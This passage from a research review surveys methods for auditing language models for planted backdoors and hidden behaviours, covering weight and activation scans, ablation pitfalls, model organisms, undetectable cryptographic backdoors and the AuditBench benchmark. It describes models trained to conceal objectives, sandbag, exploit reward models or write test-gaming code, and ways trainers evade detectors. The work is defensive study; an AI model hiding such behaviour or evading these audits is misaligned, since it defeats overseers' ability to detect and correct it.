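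Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, monitor every layer, so they don't have to choose where to look. They use singular value decomposition to find the 20 strongest directions of weight change in each layer's attention output matrix and another 20 in its MLP output matrix. They record the normal range of activity along each direction while the model handles ordinary prompts, then flag any prompt that produces activity outside one of these ranges. This caught 93% to 100% of responses to triggered prompts and falsely flagged fewer than 1% of harmless prompts.

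Each direction has its own normal range, so ordinary variation in a noisy direction doesn't hide an unusual value in a quiet one. Calibration probably works better here because it uses many prompts rather than a few clean models. But covering more layers still means that more prompts are needed to guarantee the same false-alarm rate. Zhong and Raghunathan prove that the rate after *n* ordinary prompts is at most about 2*t*/*n*, where *t* is the number of directions. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so the bound guarantees a rate below 1% only after about 256,000 prompts. Monitoring half the layers would halve that number.

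The method also needs the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan analysed the suspect model's weights without subtracting the base weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. Like other monitors, the method catches a backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger.

### Early layers or late layers?

Khilar's early window seems to conflict with two studies of adapters. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculated five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one layer, including how concentrated the changes were in a single direction. For each of three base models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters, they trained a classifier on 400 clean adapters and 100 poisoned ones, and it then classified 100 new adapters without a mistake.

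They also placed the adapter in different layers and tested how clearly clean and poisoned adapters differed in each. The separability score was 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9, 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27. This score averages four measures, each rescaled so that 0 is the worst setting tested and 1 is the best. The 0.07 therefore means that layer 9 was near the bottom on these measures, not that the backdoor was undetectable there.

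The researchers chose which layer to put the backdoor in, so these figures show how easy a backdoor is to detect in each layer, not where training would normally put it. If a trainer might deliberately hide a backdoor, the low score at layer 9 is a reason to search that layer more carefully, as in the hide-and-seek game.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, put adapters in all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and let training determine which layers would carry the backdoor. The adapters taught the model to recognise malicious prompts, but the backdoor made it call them harmless when they began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. Lelle then copied activations from a clean adapter into a backdoored one, four layers at a time. Copying the output of the final MLP matrix in layers 18 to 21 had the largest effect, reducing attack success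 from 73% to 3%. This test used only one pair of adapters. The matrices that had the largest effect were not the ones that had grown most, which is another reason not to choose sites by the size of their changes.

The studies may disagree partly because they looked for different things. Khilar searched for the trigger, which a model must recognise before it can respond, while Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found signs of the response. In Llama 3.2 3B, they took the strongest direction of change in layer 21's attention output and listed the 20 tokens it favoured most. When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, a token resembling the backdoor's output, "HACKED", had an average rank of about 5. At 1%, it was usually missing from the list.

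This fits the Gaperon-8B backdoor, where early layers detected the trigger and the final layers produced the French output. But Khilar fine-tuned the whole transformer except its embeddings, while the other two studies used adapters, so the training method could also explain the difference. Nobody has applied both approaches to the same models. For now, an auditor has some reason to look for triggers in early layers and outputs in later ones, but little reason to use the same window of layers for everything.

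### The signal fades in larger models

Lelle also looked for backdoors by measuring how much the size of the weight changes varied across an adapter's 196 matrices. This separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly in Qwen2.5-1.5B but not in the 7-billion-parameter version.

| | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift caused by poisoning (millionths) | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters (millionths) | 1.1 | 2.1 |
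| Shift ÷ standard deviation | 4.2 | 0.26 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

In the larger model, changing the random starting point altered the statistic more than poisoning did. None of the 19 statistics Lelle tried had an AUROC above 0.70. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only four clean 7B adapters, but the ranges for clean and poisoned adapters overlapped almost completely. Combining statistics might work better, but Lelle did not test this.

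The best statistic also varied between model families. In Llama 3.2 1B, the statistic that had worked perfectly in the small Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.56, while four others reached 1.00 on a test of just six adapters. A method that ran the models on prompts with various opening phrases worked in all three with the same threshold.

A much larger programme reached a similar conclusion about model size. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises several years of backdoor research funded by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The researchers found that weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when there were reference models to compare them with, but was significantly less effective on large, complex models. Searching for inputs that activate the backdoor took more computation but was arguably the most successful approach,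 especially on larger models.

Khilar's method may hold up better because it compares each token with its own normal range instead of reducing a whole adapter to one number. But there are no results for models above 0.5 billion parameters, so an auditor of a current large model can't rely on it.

### Scanners that read one fixed part

Some scanners always read the same part of a model. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, present DFBScanner, which reads only the final layer of an image classifier. That layer scores each possible class as

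score of class i = (weights for class i × image features) + bias for class i

Whatever the trigger looks like, the backdoor must give the attacker's chosen class the highest score. Training often does this partly by changing that class's weights or bias. DFBScanner calculates up to 62 statistics for each class, such as its average weight and its bias, and compares the overall pattern with that of clean models.

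In a test on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models, the method detected 97.2% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 0.95% of the clean models, taking about a millisecond per model. On a larger set, it detected the same proportion of backdoors but wrongly flagged 4.2% of clean models. The detection rate also varied with architecture. On one set of small images, it fell to 80% for the VGG16 network and 66% for a small six-layer network, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the signal spreading over several final layers.

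DFBScanner is probably the best case for a location rule, because its rule is based on how a classifier works rather than on where researchers have found backdoors. It is still not secure against a trainer who knows about it. When the researchers trained models to evade DFBScanner, detection fell to between 2.5% and 65%, though the evasion slightly reduced the models' accuracy and weakened the backdoors.

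The same reasoning is harder to apply to a language model. Its final layer scores every token in the vocabulary, and a behaviour such as agreeing with the user or writing insecure code doesn't favour any one token. A backdoor that always prints the same word might change the weights in a similar way, but DFBScanner has been tested only on images.

Some triggers have no fixed wording, so there is no token for a method like Khilar's to find. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) scans text classifiers for backdoors with such triggers, for example a particular writing style. It adjusts weights in the attention layers until the model gives a chosen answer on a few examples, then checks whether the adjustment has the same effect on other examples. In a backdoored model it usually does, probably because the adjustment activates neurons that training had already linked to that answer. The method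 doesn't need a base model, but it has to run the suspect model. Among 49 popular models on the sharing site Hugging Face, it found one that probably had a backdoor.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

An auditor with the base model can also compare activations instead of weights. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this only in the middle layer's residual stream. They ran the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these averages into related words, and added them to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what it would write.

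The differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the related words included "Culinary", and adding the difference made the model write about cakes when asked for a joke about a physicist.

Minder and colleagues gave this information to an AI agent investigating 33 model organisms with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. With five further prompts, the agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models succeeded in 39%, even with 50 prompts. Specific details were harder to identify, and the better-informed agent gave a largely complete description for only 30% of the models.

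The middle layer was therefore a good enough place to look, but the researchers chose it because they expected it to hold rich information, and they did not report a comparison with other layers. The method also doesn't require the immediate predecessor of the model being examined. In tests on ten models, it worked about as well when the researchers compared the model with its version from before chat training.

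The main doubt is whether these traces exist outside model organisms. Minder and colleagues suggest that the traces form because every training example concerns the same subject, so the model can reduce its errors by always keeping that subject active. Removing the difference from the activations made the models do worse on the fine-tuning data, which supports this explanation.

Mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces considerably, even with only one unrelated example for every ten on the subject. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. The mixture sometimes made the models learn the false facts less well, but the effect was small in two of the three models. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

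An auditor should therefore expect a weaker signal from a real model that learned its hidden behaviour from a small part of a varied training set. High success rates on narrowly trained model organisms may reflect how researchers made those models more than how well the method would work in an audit.

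## Why do auditors who trust a location rule miss things?

An auditor who trusts a location rule may look in the wrong place, or look in the right place and draw the wrong conclusion. A trainer who knows the rule can hide behaviour outside the layers it favours. Auditors also miss things when nobody is trying to evade them, because they misread what they find or because the rule came from unrepresentative evidence. Most of these problems have a partial remedy, but some backdoors cannot be found by any efficient search.

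### Information at a site may not drive the behaviour

If a fact is readable at a site, it seems natural to expect that changing that site will change what the model says. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching:

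1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the probability of "Seattle", which was 0.92.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which reduced the probability to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again with the MLP activations of five neighbouring layers copied from the clean run, and measure how much of the probability returns.

They then used ROME, a method that edits one MLP matrix, to make the model give a false answer. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase it achieved:

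rewrite score = (new probability of the false answer − old probability) ÷ (1 − old probability)

The tracing effect, which is meant to show where the model stores a fact, barely helped predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, the editing method's usual choice, its correlation with the rewrite score was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

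The comparison puts tracing at a slight disadvantage. Average scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the 94.7% probably reflects the last layer's poor results, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing the fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

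They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. In their view, tracing shows where the model carries information, while editing shows where an intervention works. An auditor can therefore still use a tracing-based rule to detect a behaviour, but the rule won't necessarily show where to remove it. A successful intervention at one layer also doesn't prove that the behaviour normally depends on that layer.

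A similar gap can exist within a single probe. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and studied a layer 20 probe for whether a statement is true. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the probe's direction into features, then ranked the features by how closely they lined up with the probe and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

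| What the researchers removed | Share of answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features near the top of both lists | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most closely aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The first row is the best evidence against the worry that probes read irrelevant information, since the model clearly used some of what this probe read. But an auditor who investigated the features most closely aligned with the probe would have spent much of their time on features with little effect. Accounting for how strongly each feature was active largely solved this problem, and 16 features chosen that way flipped 17.6% of answers.

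Even the effective features did not control honesty. In one test on 800 statements, removing the 16 shared features flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and made the model slightly less accurate. Conversely, language probes missed the Gaperon signal, even though it controlled the output.

Weights can also contain evidence of a behaviour without producing it, which is why restoring every weight that Khilar scanned left attack success at 97%. The evidence can remain after the backdoor is gone. When Khilar retrained one model's early layers on clean data, the model lost its backdoor, but the scan still ranked the trigger first.

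Such a mark can still help an auditor find or block a backdoor. For each of six models, Khilar deleted the recovered trigger word from prompts before the model read them. Average attack success fell from 100% to 5%, compared with 10% when Khilar edited the weights instead.

### Removing a site may appear to do nothing

Khilar also reset blocks of layers to their original weights. Resetting a single block of four layers never removed the backdoor, but resetting enough layers from the start of the model did. This took 7, 9 and 15 layers in the three models tested. An auditor who reset only four layers at a time would have ruled out every block, including those that contained the backdoor.

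Redundancy of this kind is one reason that ablation can lead auditors to wrongly rule out a site. Another is self-repair, in which other parts of the model compensate for the ablated part. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes a later layer that appears to take over when researchers ablate the attention heads of an earlier one.

In a well-studied example, GPT-2 Small is given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads help write that name to the output, and eight others can act as backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the model's preference for the right name as a logit difference of 2.57 between the two names. Removing the three main heads changed this by only 0.28, or about 11%. Removing them together with the backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual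 effects.

An auditor who removed only the three main heads might conclude they hardly mattered. Testing the backups one at a time in the intact model would be equally misleading. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can score the same as an irrelevant head on any measure applied to each part separately in the intact model.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much Pythia-1B compensates when individual heads are ablated, using a million tokens of text. The model compensated for the loss of many heads in its later layers, but not completely. Ablation is therefore more likely to understate a head's importance than to hide it entirely.

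Gong and colleagues' remedy is to remove the suspected parts first and then test everything else again:

backup score = effect of removing a part after the suspects are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

This method distinguished the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. The AUROC fell to about 0.40 when the first step removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the method depends on removing the right heads first. It needs only about two tests per candidate, but the auditor must already have a good set of suspects and a prompt that produces the behaviour.

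Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups are dormant. They argue that the compensating parts already push against the main ones in the intact model, so removing the main part only releases that opposition. To test this, they varied the strength of the main part's signal instead of simply deleting it:

contribution of another part = baseline + γ × signal strength

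A signal strength of 1 is normal, 0 removes the signal, and −1 replaces it with the signal for the opposite answer. A part with a negative γ is a counterweight. With a baseline of 1 and a γ of −2, for example, it would contribute −1 in normal use and +1 once the signal was removed, so it would look like a backup switching on even though its rule had not changed.

Across four models answering true-or-false questions, 68 of the 81 parts tested had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. If this account is right, an auditor could find some of these parts without ablating anything, because the strength of γ had a rank correlation of 0.73 with a measure that Ahmad and colleagues calculated from the weights alone. However, they chose the parts for their links to words about truth and falsity, so other behaviours may have fewer counterweights. Whichever explanation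 is right, an auditor shouldn't clear a site just because removing it alone had little effect.

These measurements all come from ordinary tasks, so it is uncertain how strong self-repair is in backdoors. Self-repair might explain why removing 32 heads from Qwen2.5-7B reduced the success of one backdoor by only 9%, but those may also have been the wrong heads to remove.

### Model organisms may be a poor guide

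Location rules for hidden behaviour come mostly from model organisms, which researchers usually make by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples. A behaviour that developed during long and varied training might use different features and layers from one produced by this fine-tuning. Training can affect location, since researchers in the adapter experiments confined a backdoor to whichever layers they trained.

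In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way researchers implant a behaviour affects how easily auditors can find it. They trained 61 models of about a billion parameters to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

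One of the auditing tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An automated investigator using it identified the quirk 41% of the time on average. The average was only 11% for models made with the most realistic method of implanting the quirk, which mixed it into a stage of the base model's original training.

The researchers also made 96 student models, which learned a quirk by imitating the answers of a model that already had it. Students of directly trained models averaged 16%. Students whose teachers had learned from pairs of better and worse answers were the hardest to read, at 6%. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so random variation between training runs probably doesn't explain these gaps.

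These results cast doubt on detection rates from standard model organisms, but they don't show that the quirks moved to other layers. For each tool, the researchers read only two or three layers and kept the best score, so a low score could mean the quirk was in another layer or was weak in every layer. The models were also small and their quirks harmless, so the results may differ for behaviours such as sandbagging in a larger model.

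Making training data more varied does not reliably solve the problem. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, because doing so weakened the traces they studied. But when Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts of quirk-related and unrelated data, the oracle's accuracy fell in two of eight comparisons, rose in two and barely changed in four.

More natural models can be easier to audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 models with the same kinds of quirk. They used the logit lens, which translates a layer's activations into words, and found that the quirk was easier to read in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). Crude training can hide a behaviour as well as expose it, so an auditor can't correct for artificial training just by assuming that real behaviours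 are harder to find.

Some model organisms barely have the behaviour that researchers tried to give them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 models from AuditBench before using them. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. If a search of one of the other six found nothing, the location rule might not be at fault.

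The choice of model organisms also favours easy cases. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* points out that researchers build models whose misbehaviour ordinary testing can catch, because they need to confirm that it is there. Auditors most need to look inside a model when ordinary testing would miss the misbehaviour. A comment on the post *Your model organisms might be fried* says that models with planted secrets often reveal them in the text they generate. The commenter predicts that future deceptive models won't do this.

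There is much less evidence about behaviour that nobody planted. The best example in this report is the false statements that some Chinese models make about politically sensitive subjects, which probes at 30% to 90% depth detected well. This is some reason to think that probing a broad band of layers also works for unplanted behaviour, but it doesn't show which parts of the model produce the falsehoods. Probing a broad band can also fail, as when one probe missed the "Fanatic" model at every layer reported.

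### A search can confirm its own rule

If auditors examine only the middle layers, everything they find will be in the middle layers. They may then treat those findings as evidence for the rule they used to choose those layers.

Suppose each of 100 models has 32 layers and one hidden behaviour. The behaviour is in one of eight middle layers in 40 of the models and elsewhere in the other 60. An auditor can inspect eight layers per model and always finds the behaviour if it is in one of them. The table gives the average results of three ways to choose the layers.

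| Layers inspected in each model | Found in the middle 8 | Found elsewhere | Apparent share in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The middle 8 | 40 | 0 | 100% |
| 6 of the middle 8 and 2 others, at random | 30 | 5 | 86% |
| 8 of all 32, at random | 10 | 15 | 40% |

The first auditor records 40 finds, all in the middle layers, while the other 60 models look clean. A colleague using these records might estimate a 95% chance that a hidden behaviour is in the middle layers. Suppose that colleague thinks a new model is 50% likely to have a hidden behaviour, then inspects its middle layers and finds nothing. They would lower the probability of a hidden behaviour from 50% to 5%. If they used the true share of 40% instead of 95%, they would lower it only to 38%.

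Choosing layers completely at random gives the right share on average, but the auditor finds only 25 behaviours instead of 40. The mixed plan finds 35, and the auditor can correct its bias by dividing the number of finds in each group by the chance of inspecting a layer in that group:

middle layers: 30 ÷ (6/8) = 40

other layers: 5 ÷ (2/24) = 60

This restores the true share of 40%. The correction is imprecise because each find outside the middle counts as 12. There could easily be three or seven such finds by chance instead of five, which would change the estimated share to 53% or 32%. Even so, a few random inspections in every audit would gradually reveal a bad rule.

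Choosing layers at random corrects for where auditors look, but not for differences in how well their method works across layers. If inspections in the example succeeded 90% of the time in the middle layers and 30% elsewhere, random inspection would produce 9 finds in the middle and 4.5 outside, so the middle layers would appear to hold 67% of the hidden behaviours.

Research on self-repair may have had this problem. Ahmad and colleagues point out that earlier studies measured how strongly each part pushes the output towards particular words. This measure is less reliable further from the output, which they say is why researchers had found compensating parts only in late layers. Their own method may have the same bias. They chose candidates by the words each part promotes at the output, and their four main examples are all in the last third of the model.

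The available tools also influence where researchers look. Tiwari and colleagues chose layer 20 partly because a public sparse autoencoder existed for it, although an earlier study had found that probe accuracy peaked at layer 21. A difference of one layer probably matters little, but if many researchers use the same few autoencoders, their findings will cluster in the same layers.

Model organisms make part of this problem easier to solve. Researchers know that each organism should contain a hidden behaviour, so they can count the failed searches that, in a real audit, would be mistaken for evidence of a clean model. They could also confine behaviours to randomly chosen layers and measure how often a method finds them in each layer, which would provide the missing detection probabilities, at least for planted behaviours.

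### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

In all the cases so far, a wider or better search might have found the behaviour. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that this is not always possible. They constructed backdoors that an auditor cannot detect even with the model's architecture, weights and training data. The proof relies on four assumptions:

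- The network learns over random features, meaning that its first layer has fixed random weights and training adjusts only what comes after it.
- The attacker controls the random numbers used in training, even if they must use a prescribed algorithm and dataset.
- Certain mathematical problems used in cryptography have no efficient solution.
- The auditor has only a realistic amount of computing time.

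The attacker chooses first-layer weights that look random but contain a secret pattern. Distinguishing them from honestly random weights would require solving a computationally hard problem. Neither following a location rule nor examining every site can help an auditor of such a network.

Khilar lists two extensions from 2026, one to pretrained image models and the other to a class of deep networks in which even unlimited computing power would not reveal the backdoor. The attacker constructs the weights in both cases, so it remains open whether a model could learn such a backdoor from poisoned examples, which is how most of the backdoors in this report arose.

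Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that poisoned training data could not give a model a backdoor whose trigger rule is cryptographically hard to reconstruct. If an attacker teaches a model a secret trigger rule using examples labelled as triggered or ordinary, a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule about equally well. If a rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the attacker can't teach it to the model this way either.

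Kaneko tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, each position had a secret weight, and whether a sequence was a trigger depended on the remainder after dividing the weighted sum by 1,024. Kaneko also tested three published backdoors triggered by sentence structure, writing style or word patterns. The attacker and defender had the same number of examples. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

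| Trigger rule | Accuracy of the backdoored model | Accuracy of the defender |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights on all 16 positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Three published backdoors | 79–90% | 80–88% |

Under the hard rule, the backdoored models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. They had memorised examples without learning the rule. This result also weakens Haralambiev's argument about triggers chosen by a pseudorandom function, because training on labelled examples could not teach a model to recognise new triggers of that kind.

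The defender in Kaneko's result needs labelled examples of the trigger, and an auditor usually has none, so the result is less reassuring for an auditor than it first appears. Kaneko tried to get these examples with an existing trigger-search tool. When the trigger was one or two specific strings of text, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight strings the defender needed more, and with ten most attempts failed.

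The proof also does not cover attackers who write the weights directly, control the randomness of training, or design the training inputs around a secret key. An auditor who receives a finished model from an untrusted developer may have no way to tell whether the developer did any of these things.

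## Do location rules help in full audits?

In a full audit, the auditor starts with a suspect model and has to name its hidden behaviour. Researchers have run such audits to compare tools rather than locations, so the results can't show whether a location rule helps. They show that auditors must do more than read a good location, and that prompting a model can reveal more than looking inside it.

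### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues built from Llama 3.3 70B, covers 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user at every opportunity and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. To teach each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 synthetic documents that described the behaviour, written as reports on fictional tests of the model.

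Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. In the milder version, the models learned from confessions that another model had rewritten to remove the admission. In the stronger version, training also penalised the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of preventing confessions gives 56 models.

The investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the suspect model. Sheshadri and colleagues tested it with chat alone and with each of 12 additional tools, running it 16 times per model in each of the 13 settings. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

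| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the suspect model continues raw text with no chat formatting. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. Both methods can expose what a model learned in training without asking it a question it has learned to deflect. They helped only when a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write its own prompts, it didn't try text completion at all in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

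Five of the 12 tools worked on the model's activations, and none of them matched the three best prompting tools. Whether they improved on chat alone depended on how the researchers had trained the suspect model.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change with internal tools (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 either way |
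| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 |

Even in the first group, where internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, the best prompting tool reached 86.6%. In the last group, almost nothing worked, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

These rates are probably higher than an auditor could expect in practice, because every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour and the agent gets ten guesses. Since no model is clean, the benchmark also doesn't measure how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour that isn't there.

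### Why layers 40 and 50?

Each internal tool read or changed a single layer of the 80.

| Tool | Layer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 40 | Among the two best internal tools; beat chat alone on 8 of 14 behaviours |
| Steering towards confession | 40 | Among the two best internal tools; beat chat alone on 8 of 14 behaviours |
| Steering towards honesty | 40 | Worse than chat alone |
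| Sparse autoencoder | 50 | Little benefit |
| Logit lens | 50 | Little benefit |

The two best tools and the worst tool all used layer 40. No tool ran at both layer 40 and layer 50, so these results can't separate the effect of the layer from the effect of the tool. Szablewski and colleagues also found little valid signal with sparse autoencoders, though in much smaller models. That is some reason to attribute the weak results at layer 50 to the tool rather than the layer.

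The appendices give no reason for either layer. They describe tests of nine steering strengths, 11 thresholds for filtering the autoencoder's output and 15 thresholds for the logit lens, all at fixed layers. The autoencoder was a public one from the company Goodfire, so its layer may have come with the tool. Both choices are consistent with the evidence that the middle of the residual stream is a good place to read, but the benchmark doesn't test whether it is.

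Full runs of the agent took too many resources to use for adjusting the tools, so Sheshadri and colleagues ran each tool on a fixed set of prompts and asked a language model whether the output was strong evidence of the hidden behaviour. The same test could compare all 80 layers for the logit lens and for steering, since neither needs a newly trained network for each layer. The comparison would be harder for sparse autoencoders, which do need one.

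Two of the behaviours suggest how much a better layer could help, and the first is a bias against regulating AI. In document-trained models with the milder training against confession, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 when it also had the autoencoder. The autoencoder's output included features related to AI governance, which led the agent to ask about policy until the bias appeared. Layer 50 was therefore an adequate place to look for this behaviour, although the agent succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two prompting tools.

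The other behaviour was writing code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder again found relevant features, including one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding, and failed to identify the behaviour. A better location rule would not have helped, because the agent already had the evidence but couldn't use it.

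### Human teams and natural behaviour

AuditBench follows an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran with human teams in 2025. The model in that game had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the automatic scorers used in training, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Szablewski and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques in the game, and that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features.

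This is good evidence that people can find a concealed objective partly by looking inside a model. It provides very little evidence about where they should look, because the game involved one model and four teams, and a team can't repeat the search once it knows the answer. Prompting alone isn't always enough. In another 2025 game, about sandbagging, auditors who could only chat with the models failed to identify the underperforming ones.

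Both AuditBench and the 2025 game used planted behaviour, which may be easier to find than behaviour that arises naturally. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested internal tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They collected unexpected responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the output range of a short function called randomNum as 2 to 9, when it was 2 to 11. This kind of mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

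In the test, Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and estimated the probability that a proposed edit would change the behaviour, either with no tools or with up to five uses of one tool. The tool was an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary words.

None of the location rules helped in full audits. Across different numbers of tool uses and token positions, the change in AUROC on Gemma was between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. The researchers got the same result with a second target model and with predictors from two other companies. These sweeps did not vary the layer, so a better layer might have helped. Another explanation is that the tools' outputs usually included both the prompt feature and the behaviour but hardly ever connected the two. For edits that changed the behaviour,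 the natural-language autoencoder's output gave the cause only 0.6% of the time.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to find because they look out of place. If a model is keeping a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for a concept that is active even though the prompt doesn't mention it. When an ordinary part of the prompt causes the behaviour, nothing looks out of place. A layer that works well for finding planted behaviours could therefore be much less useful for finding natural ones.

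The test differs from an audit because the behaviour was already known and the predictor could not use activation patching or steering, which come close to performing the edit being predicted. The result is a reason for caution about tools that only read activations, but it does not apply to every kind of internal search.

### Searching for a pattern

An auditor could look for a characteristic pattern of activity instead of a place. The backdoor scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft does this once it has extracted candidate triggers from the model's own output. When a prompt begins with the real trigger, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attends to them very little. The output also becomes more predictable and moves away from the model's usual answer. In simplified form, the scanner gives each candidate the score

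score = a × attention from the prompt to the candidate + b × randomness of the output + c × log-likelihood of the usual answer

The lowest scores are the most suspicious. For backdoors with a fixed output, the weights a, b and c are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. For backdoors that insert security flaws into code, they are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, because randomness is a weaker clue when many different outputs are possible. The scanner then tries the ten lowest-scoring candidates on new prompts to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

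Of the scanner's three terms, only the attention term requires a choice of layers. The scanner averages this term over every head in the chosen set, and the researchers illustrate the pattern with layers 12 to 19 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. The method therefore still contains a location rule, but the rule is broad and applies to only one term. This may be one reason the method transfers so well between models of different sizes.

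The scanner detected most of the fixed-output backdoors and five of the six that inserted security flaws. Its misses had two main causes. Sometimes it failed to isolate the trigger in the model's output, which no choice of layers could have fixed. In other cases the trigger was among the candidates but did not rank in the top ten, and a better set of layers might have helped.

The scanner's larger weakness is that it relies on the model's output to reveal the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues generated 512 texts from their Harry Potter model without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have set off the behaviour. They used simpler sampling than the scanner does, so this is not a direct test of it. Microsoft also says that the scanner works best on backdoors with fixed outputs and may miss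 other kinds, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

### Recovering a trigger from the behaviour

Qin, Hua and colleagues approached the problem from the other end. They assumed that the auditor can guess the bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, but not what sets it off. They also limited themselves to triggers with a meaning, such as any mention of fruit, instead of a fixed string. Their simplest method has three steps:

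1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and calculate how the residual stream at one layer would have to change to make the backdoor's response more likely.
2. Compare that direction of change with the direction of each feature in a sparse autoencoder for the same layer.
3. Read the descriptions of the best-matching features, which should include the trigger.

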